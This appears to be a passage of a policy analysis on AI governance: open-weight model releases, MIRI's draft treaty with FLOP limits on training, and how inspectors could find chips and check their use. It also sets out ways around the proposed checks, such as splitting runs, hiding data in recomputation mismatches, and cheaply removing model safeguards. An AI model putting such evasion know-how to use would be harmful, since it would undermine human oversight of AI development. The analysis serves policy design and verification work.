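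But restrictions would mainly affect people who obey them. If Chinese models were banned, law-abiding American companies would have to fall back on Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months behind K3.1 Pro, while criminals could keep using the better model. Security teams would be affected more than most because they often can't send their employers' data to an outside company. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 with partners such as Microsoft, IBM and CrowdStrike, argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own equipment.

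Brookings and the industry letter that Microsoft hosts recommend that the United States instead compete by publishing better models. People who want a model on their own machines will take the best one available. If it is American, an American laboratory can test it before release, and other countries will depend less on China. Announcement 48 strengthens this case by making the supply of Chinese models less certain. Shivam describes Indian companies that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models and now can't be sure about future releases.

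If American companies published open models, China and criminals could download them too. They would gain little from a model no better than the best Chinese open one. But if a company published its newest model, open models would no longer lag months behind the best American ones, and the United States would give away the lead that a national project is supposed to protect. American companies also have no obvious commercial reason to publish anything good enough to compete with their own products.

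The Manhattan Institute's proposal tries to supply that reason by offering antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases. Competitors who agree on what to withhold or which customers to refuse risk breaking antitrust law. With protection, they could share warnings about distillation and coordinate their security. If each company published a model's weights six months after it began selling the model, the release would add little to what criminals already had, because at the current lag Chinese open models would be about as good by then.

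That calculation could change if chip shortages or Announcement 48 slowed Chinese releases. A six-month-old American model might then be far better than any other open model, and the schedule would make the United States the main source of new AI for everybody. The schedule would therefore have to depend on what outsiders already have, and the evaluators would need the power to cancel a release. Companies might also use the protection to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors.

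If the US government blocked an American company from releasing a model, it might have to defend the order in court, an obstacle the Chinese ministries do not face. In disputes over encryption software in the 1990s, judges held that source code can be speech protected by the First Amendment. It is unsettled whether this protection extends to weights, which are billions of numbers that no one can read as text.

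### Before and after publication

By 6 July 2026 the US Commerce Department had withdrawn its June order restricting access to Fable 5, according to a trade digest from the Shenzhen government. Anthropic could let foreign users back in because it had kept control of the weights. If it had published them in May, the order would have come too late to restrict access.

Encryption software shows what can happen when a government acts after publication. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages. Copies soon spread abroad, although US law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. By then people all over the world were using the program, and a conviction would not have removed it from their computers.

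K3 is far larger than PGP, but it still fits on an external hard disk. A government can order Hugging Face to delete a model, which will stop some casual users. It can also forbid cloud companies to run the model, which would affect many more people. Neither measure stops someone who has a copy and the chips to run it. Users can also train the model further, remove its safeguards or distil it into a smaller one, so officials would soon be looking for many different files. China's draft attempts none of this. It excludes whatever is already public, and Shivam finds nothing in it that would require companies to stop using models they have downloaded.

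Published weights fall behind the frontier, but they remain as useful to criminals as when they were released. They may become more useful as people write better software around them and the chips to run them get cheaper.

Governments have much more power before a model is published. Frontier developers are few, well known and dependent on large numbers of chips. If one of them stopped publishing, people would have to rely on the next best open model. China alone could currently lengthen the lag by only about three months, because people could still download Ergo. To lengthen it much further, the United States and other countries with capable laboratories, such as France, would also have to stop their companies from publishing open models.

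Governments would also need models to be tested for dangerous abilities before developers publish the weights, because the weights can't be recalled afterwards. Moonshot left only 11 days between K3's launch and the publication of its weights. A licence granted automatically on filing leaves no time for such tests. A longer review would allow time, but the laboratory's staff or foreign spies might leak the weights during it, and one leak would have the same effect as an official release.

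## What a ban would have to prohibit

A rule against publishing weights would still let companies train more capable models in private, and those models could leak. A ban would apply to the training itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text for one. All four writers work at MIRI, and two of them, Barnett and Scher, also wrote the comparison of a national project with a halt. They want the United States and China to adopt the agreement first and then bring in other countries. It would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They describe the numbers in it as guesses that negotiators should revise.

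### The limits on training

Article I of the draft forbids countries from developing or deploying superintelligence, or letting anyone in their territory do so. This would be almost impossible to apply on its own, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test a model for that. Article II therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the limits define the offence.

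| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| More than 10²² FLOP, but within the limits above | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Free |

The upper limit is well below the training compute leading developers now use. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 had passed 10²⁵, beginning with GPT-4. Under the agreement, no company could repeat any of these training runs.

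The lowest limit is meant to leave hobbyists and small laboratories alone. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100-equivalents is also the most computing power anyone would be allowed to keep outside monitored facilities, so anyone trying to break the upper limit in secret would have to run the permitted chips for that long or hide more of them.

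A developer would have to report a training run between the two limits in advance to the coalition's technical body and give its staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

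The definitions close some obvious loopholes. "Training" includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and large searches for good settings, so a developer gains nothing by giving part of the work another name. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The draft counts the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so training with 8-bit numbers doesn't lower the count.

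### What people could still do

Hundreds of millions of people could keep using the existing versions of ChatGPT and similar services. Companies could keep their data centres, under supervision, though the owner of a few dozen chips might have to move them to a larger centre and use them remotely. Chip factories could keep operating if inspectors can track what they produce.

Research on particular uses of AI would stay legal too, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could exempt even runs above 10²⁴ FLOP if they were for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests, but either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

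The draft is much narrower than a ban on AI but considerably wider than a ban on superintelligence. It would forbid anyone to train a new model like GPT-4, which people have used since 2023 without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues defend this margin by arguing that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. A limit set too low would deprive the world of some useful products but could be raised later, whereas they think there may be no chance to correct one set too high.

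### Other versions of a ban

The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a moratorium above that level and regulation from 10²¹ FLOP, with safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. It also called for a ban on human-level AI, however little computing power it took.

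Miotti's moratorium would require countries to prohibit the training, transfer, possession and use of any system above the cap, for civilian or military purposes. If it took effect now, a university with DeepSeek-R1 on its servers would be breaking the law, and so would anyone who used a current chatbot. In 2023, few models were large enough to be affected. His text also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so it is unclear how to count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers mostly use.

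Miotti, who went on to found ControlAI, still argued in September 2026 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning shot. That month, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills for a ban. Such national laws could prepare for an international agreement, but they would not bind laboratories in China.

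The proposal most similar to MIRI's draft is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same FLOP limits but is more lenient about mid-sized runs. A developer would report the run and could proceed if the new international agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. Under MIRI's draft, the developer would have to wait for the inspector to respond. The training rules in the book's treaty contain no list of approved techniques.

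The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably". Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that tens of thousands of people had signed it. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists concerns ranging from unemployment and lost freedoms to national security and human extinction. People can sign the statement without agreeing on which of these concerns matters most.

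They can do so partly because the Statement leaves the hard choices open. It has no FLOP limit or inspections, and does not specify who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus. The organisers' polling gives some idea of the second condition. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. That shows support for a prohibition in principle, but respondents were not asked to give up next year's chatbots, which is roughly what a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would mean.

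Scher and colleagues give somewhat more concrete conditions for lifting their ban. These might include a research field with years of success in solving safety problems, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions still leave much to the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time.

### How better methods wear down a limit

A FLOP limit restricts how much computing goes into a model, but better methods get more out of the same amount. Suppose they divide the FLOP needed for a given result by g every year. After t years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what takes 10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP today. It therefore matches a present-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a hundred times larger, when gᵗ = 100, or

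t = ln(100) / ln(g).

The table gives the results for three values of g, and for two smaller runs as well.

| Yearly improvement | Time to match DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Time to match the largest Chinese runs (2 × 10²⁵) | Time to match 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

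Unrestricted runs of 10²² FLOP would take twice as long as runs of 10²⁴ FLOP to catch up with a 10²⁶ FLOP run, or about 8.4 years at the slowest of these rates.

Scher and colleagues take the figure of three from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The study's 95 per cent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, so the hundredfold gap could close in under three years or last for nearly eight.

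Ho and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, which misses much of what developers now gain from post-training. Estimates that compare models by their scores on tests of ability can come out higher, at a factor of 6 or even 60 a year. The estimate of 60 is the least reliable, because tuning to well-known tests and distillation from larger models can both inflate a small model's score. Under a ban, developers would have no new, larger models to distill from, but they could still use Kimi K3 and other published models. They might therefore approach the level of the last models before the ban quite quickly and then slow down.

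The limit already restricts AI development less than it did when MIRI proposed it. If training methods have improved threefold a year since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, then by the end of 2026 a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that would have taken about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when R1 came out, twice as much as R1 itself took. Scher and colleagues expected something like this and set the limit low partly to allow for it, but a low limit can allow for only so much improvement.

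Miotti proposed lowering the cap over time. His treaty provides for a review at least once a year, because he expected dangerous systems to need less and less computing. This would work only for a while. If the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to about 10²² after four years to stay equally strict. The largest set of chips allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink proportionally, from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so monitoring would by then have to cover some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

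### Restricting research as well

For this reason they think it necessary to restrict research into better methods, though they would rather not and call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. If a research ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to 20 per cent, it would be 25 years before a training run at the limit could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run today. An agreement meant to last for decades depends more on this rate of improvement than on the exact FLOP limit.

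Average rates can also mislead. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body expecting steady improvement would have little warning of another such jump. Someone might also find an approach quite different from today's neural networks that needs far fewer chips, and a FLOP limit would then hardly matter.

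Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs;
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or to evade the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would divide this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to stop. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. The agreement would ban better chips because a more efficient chip does more computing for the same electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

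The main difficulty is separating prohibited work from permitted work. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, which looks like the kind of specific application that the draft encourages. To enforce a rule that allowed research on translation but not on general-purpose AI, an official would have had to recognize from a paper about translation that the method would change the whole field. The list of approved techniques helps, because developers would need permission to use a new method in a run above 10²² FLOP, but it would not stop the idea from spreading.

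Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A wider ban on publishing about machine learning would raise the same constitutional question. It would also affect far more people, because machine learning has a large civilian industry whose staff publish papers every week, which nuclear weapons never had.

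A ban on large runs might slow research even without these restrictions, since laboratories often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. Nobody knows by how much, because the historical rates of progress come from years when computing power was growing quickly and almost everyone was allowed to look for improvements.

### Models that are already public

MIRI's draft does not try to recall published weights. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them, but feasible to stop large modifications. To do that, the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on all further training of models that predate the agreement. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took more compute than the strict limit allows, so nobody could train equivalent models from scratch, but anyone could keep, copy and run the existing ones.

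The limit on unmonitored chips would restrict some of this use. It applies to memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so anyone who wanted to run K3 at normal speed would need a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1 needs only about 670 gigabytes and gpt-oss-120B about 60, so people could run both in private. Scher and colleagues added the memory rule to prevent secret training across many small sites, and its effect on K3 seems to be a side benefit. The If Anyone Builds It treaty limits only speed, so a collection of slow chips with plenty of memory could run K3 without supervision.

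In monitored facilities, inspectors would make sure that chips are running old models and not training new ones. For example, the technical body could slow the connections between chips, because with current methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running one. If the body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Smaller modifications would remain easy. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 10²² FLOP is enough to train it on another 45 billion tokens without anyone's permission. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Someone might also divide a large modification into small ones. In a year, 16 H100s could complete about 50 runs of just under 10²² FLOP, which together would use about five times the limit for further training. A court might well treat these as one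 run, but the definitions contain no rule for adding them up.

A developer could also use an old model to write training data for a new one. The draft doesn't limit the computing used for this, because generating data changes no weights. But data generation is among the methods the approved list covers, so inspectors could refuse it in runs above 10²² FLOP, though they would never see it in smaller runs.

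None of the fifteen articles forbids a company from publishing the weights of a closed model it trained before the agreement. Anthropic could legally release Fable 5 the day after the agreement was signed, and anyone who stole the weights could publish them at any time. A company no longer allowed to train better models would have less to gain from keeping its old ones closed, though it could still charge for access to them. Laboratories could also train and publish more capable models during negotiations. ChinaTalk expected a rush of releases before China's new export rules, and a ban would give companies a stronger reason to hurry.

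This kind of ban would hold the danger from criminals at the level of the best model in circulation when it takes effect. That would still be a large improvement on a danger that grows every few months. Miotti's prohibition on possession would go further on paper. A government could enforce it fairly easily against hosting companies, but to enforce it against private users, police would have to search for files that fit on an ordinary hard disk. A middle course would add to MIRI's limits a ban on publishing any more weights. That ban would be simple to write and could still prevent the release of models that are now closed.

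### Objections to the limits

The most obvious drawback of a ban is the loss of whatever better AI would have provided, including medical discoveries. Scher and colleagues concede this and also expect losses to industry and financial markets and an end to the American lead. They argue that existing models and specialised systems would continue to bring benefits, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task. The rest gave a lower probability or none. For someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and expects AI to cure common diseases, a halt of several decades could easily do more harm than good.

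The length of the halt matters almost as much. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would not be enough. They would rather plan for a long halt, since governments could end it early. Critics may doubt that ending it would be easy if the organisation running it had inspectors, a budget and a veto for each of two rivals.

Others object that FLOP limits are arbitrary. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is not noticeably more dangerous than one of 0.9 × 10²⁴, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. Scher and colleagues agree that a limit on abilities would be better, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas the FLOP can be estimated in advance. They also note that earlier treaties used round numbers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests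 to 150 kilotons, although a slightly larger test would not have been noticeably more dangerous.

The comparison holds only in part, because a kiloton does as much damage now as it did in 1974, while the same number of FLOPs produces a more capable model every year. The treaty body would have to keep adjusting its limit, and the parties could dispute each adjustment.

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit for the industry. According to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They would assess models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Unlike a FLOP count, a perplexity score keeps its meaning as methods improve, and developers can often forecast it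 from smaller runs. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do after post-training. The proposal would also let companies continue once they had adequate safeguards, so its effect would depend heavily on who decided what was adequate.

Scher and colleagues worry most about the objection concerning computing used to run a model rather than train it. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have obtained better answers by letting models reason for longer, and people can also run many copies or try again. None of this counts towards a training limit. Kimi K3, for example, completed the British testers' simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If that means a 10 per cent chance each time, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), without training anything. Ten attempts are too few to establish the exact rate, but repeated attempts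 generally make a success more likely.

The draft deals with this only indirectly. Its definition of AI methods excludes prompting and other techniques that do not change a model's weights. The technical body would watch for new ways to get more out of old models and could lower the training limits in response, but lower limits would not affect the old models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends heavily on training remaining the main source of progress. In August 2025, they judged that running existing AI did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. K3, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 came out after that, but when Scher and colleagues (2026) published the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still thought it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today".

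If a published model could do a large share of AI research by itself, a ban on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people use models, which would be far more invasive and might not work at all on private machines. Scher and colleagues give this as a main reason to agree on a halt before anyone trains such a model.

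## Finding the chips and checking their use

A limit on training is worth little unless each country can tell whether the others are keeping to it. Inspectors would start with chips, which are much easier to track than weights or methods. A frontier training run needs thousands of them, and they are so expensive that few individuals own even 16 H100s. Inspectors could also tell AI chips apart from smartphone chips made in the same factory, because AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in a neural network, and far more fast memory than other chips.

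### A short supply chain

Most AI chips depend on the same few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same share for TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. These figures date from 2025.

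Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. If he is right, inspectors could track nearly all new AI chips by monitoring those three factories. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a looser upper bound of fewer than two dozen plants in 2023, counting all those that made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation.

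China is the main exception. American and Taiwanese sales records would not show the chips made by Huawei, which by Somala and Bye's figures could make up to 750,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 2,000 a day. In a month, a thousand H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows for one training run. Foreign inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories from the start, a difficulty that Scher and colleagues mention only in passing. Their draft would halt production at any plant where inspectors could not track the output.

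Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making the best chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than it would take to develop the more advanced monitoring tools.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Under Appendix D of the draft agreement, each government has to find the chips in its own territory, and the other parties have to check that it has not missed or hidden any.

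Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to report them. Officials would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Scher and colleagues expect even secret government programmes to have bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records, interview technicians and visit suspicious sites.

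Electricity use can reveal large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the power lines and waste heat. Some factories use as much power, so inspectors might visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Small sites are harder to detect this way, because sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

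| H100s at one site | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering sites above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 9.5 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 5 years | Year 2 |

The times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

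The timetable starts with the largest sites because they hold most of the chips and could break the limit soonest. But a site with 9,000 chips would have until Day 10 to register and could finish a prohibited run in just over three days. The resulting model would probably be no better than those already in circulation, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing. The draft also sets conflicting deadlines for the smallest sites. Article V requires countries to locate and consolidate every group of chips above the limit within 120 days, whereas the appendix allows two years.

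Nobody knows how many chips are already missing from the official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government could find many of these chips more easily than foreigners could, but it would then have to declare them.

Even a very good count would miss enough chips for a prohibited run. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 per cent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expects China to have in 2026, 4,600 would be unaccounted for. At a single site, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, but would need 21 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A count could therefore make it very hard to repeat the largest training runs in secret, though less so as training methods improved. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a group that waited a year could match the 21-month run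 in seven months with the same chips.

### Following new chips and moving old ones

Monitoring would follow new chips from the factories that make processors and memory through testing, packaging and sale to installation at a registered site. Countries in the agreement could usually sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would require the consent of both the United States and China. This is because a factory can supply a country for years after the country leaves the agreement, whereas AI chips typically last only a few years. Because chips are short-lived, the missing stock should also slowly lose its value, as long as no new chips are added to it.

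Watching factories has some precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases x-ray them. But a person can carry an AI chip in one hand, so inspectors would have to count chips inside the factory.

Groups of chips above the limit would have to be kept at registered sites. Large data centres could stay where they are once inspectors had equipped them for monitoring, while groups of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally move to larger centres. Governments could offer to buy chips or subsidise electricity to encourage owners to cooperate.

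Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed, since someone might repair them.

Chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method would work best against ordinary smugglers, since a government might be able to tamper with the chips. Existing chips would also need a software update, which their owners could refuse.

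### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 16 chips perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

They need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, when a run requires approval, and five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate a week and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and 50 per cent utilisation.

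So the limit does little to stop unapproved runs of medium size. Anyone with 16 H100s could complete one in under three weeks without supervision, which Scher and colleagues accept. But the limit makes a prohibited run impractical, because few people would continue one for five years on chips that might wear out before it finished.

Better methods would reduce the time needed. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match what a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do today.

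| Start of the run | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve 20 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 5 years |
| In 1 year | 20 months | 4.1 years |
| In 2 years | 7 months | 3.4 years |
| In 3 years | 2 months | 2.9 years |

At the faster rate, someone who waited three years to start would finish almost two years before someone who started now. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore depends on the research ban as much as the training limits do.

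A lower limit would help only briefly, and it would give inspectors many more small owners to find. In his August 2025 talk, Scher set the limit at eight H100s, and the later draft says the treaty body might have to return to that number. Halving the number of chips doubles the time a run takes, but a threefold yearly improvement would cancel that in less than eight months.

### Telling training from ordinary use

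Once chips are at a registered site, inspectors have to check that they are used only to run existing models or do permitted training. The simplest method uses measurements that data centres already collect. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. At that rate, it would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 jobs even if operators were honest, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to disguise their work.

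Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. When several groups train one model together, each works on different data, and they regularly exchange the resulting changes to the weights. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has about 670 billion parameters, one set of changes is about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a link of one gigabyte a second, a limit that US officials have considered, each exchange would take 22 minutes. If a run needed 100,000 exchanges, the exchanges alone would take more than four years. The limit would affect running a model much less, as long as each group can hold a full copy, because the groups would then exchange little besides questions and answers, and a page of text is only a few kilobytes.

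This works only while training needs so much communication. Researchers are developing methods that exchange less data, and Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3 is 280 times larger, so these projects do not show that anyone could train a frontier model that way. But if the methods keep improving, many small groups of chips in different places could do together what the limit of 16 prevents each from doing alone. The draft forbids owners from linking such groups and restricts research into training across many sites, but both rules are harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

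Inspectors can also ask for a record of what the chips did and repeat part of it. They choose jobs at random and run them again on separate computers that both sides trust. If an operator has misreported a fraction p of its records, the probability that k random checks include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of finding misreporting that affects only one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

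The operator will not want a rival government to read those records, which may contain customers' data and trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It calculates a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint, for all the data passing through. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the inspectors later question a record, the operator submits it to a secure facility, where any alteration would change the hash. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device so that neither side has to trust a processor the other made.

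The device checks what enters and leaves the building. It is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from getting out, but it could not by itself stop the run. Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, in which some data could be hidden. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a large site could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think making the calculations exactly repeatable could largely solve this. DeepSeek has published software for doing so, they note, and in this case an open release might make a ban easier to check.

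### How much of this exists

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspections, sales records and power meters | Already in use for other purposes |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Feasible soon with software for existing chips |
| Recognising training from power and network use | Works with cooperative operators |
| Network devices and re-running of work | Designs, simulations and small pilots |
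| Tamper-resistant meters and locks inside chips | No working prototypes |

According to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, outsiders can already verify that some chips are genuine Nvidia products with current security updates, and can check what code is running in a protected part of the chip. H100s also count their operations, but Ansari warns that the counters are for finding faults and that a determined owner could change them.

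A meter that a hostile government could not falsify would take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the new features. If companies began at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues draw on the same 2024 study but use its estimate of two to five years for development. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025. They hope that adding the features to existing chips would take only one or two more years if governments were already tracking the chips.

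External devices could be ready sooner because they work with existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, concludes that the data-centre checks it describes could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Their simulation handled only 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They argue that existing network equipment can work at the higher speed, but nobody has built the complete device.

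Two companies are building pilots. The engineering firm Amodo is testing network devices and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with two servers that together hold 16 H100s. A government-funded institute will attack the system without showing Lucid its test plan beforehand, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

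Lucid's pilot used sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft would leave unmonitored, so it was far smaller than the sites that matter most. Lucid calls scaling up to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem and says its system is not good enough for a treaty. It aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Power meters would therefore have to be combined with other checks.

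Proving which version of a model a company is running is a narrower task and looks easier. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could do it, and Anthropic has promised a prototype. Such proof would help a data centre show that it was running an approved old model. Lawfare also describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic of a check that kept the parties' data private. The parties could inspect each other's code for the check.

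People would still have to guard the equipment. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya assumes that seals and cameras won't reliably stop a capable state from tampering with hardware, so he wants continuous control over who enters a data centre and what they touch. He is somewhat reassured that a state cheating in secret would have to evade every check every time. But a check can also find a mismatch because of faulty software or a cosmic ray that changes one bit in a chip's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, and it would deter nobody if they excused them all. The parties would have to test the system for false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

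If governments adopted a ban in 2027, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, power meters and slower connections. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check, so poor tools would cut hospitals and businesses off from AI they were allowed to use, but would not necessarily make the ban unsafe.

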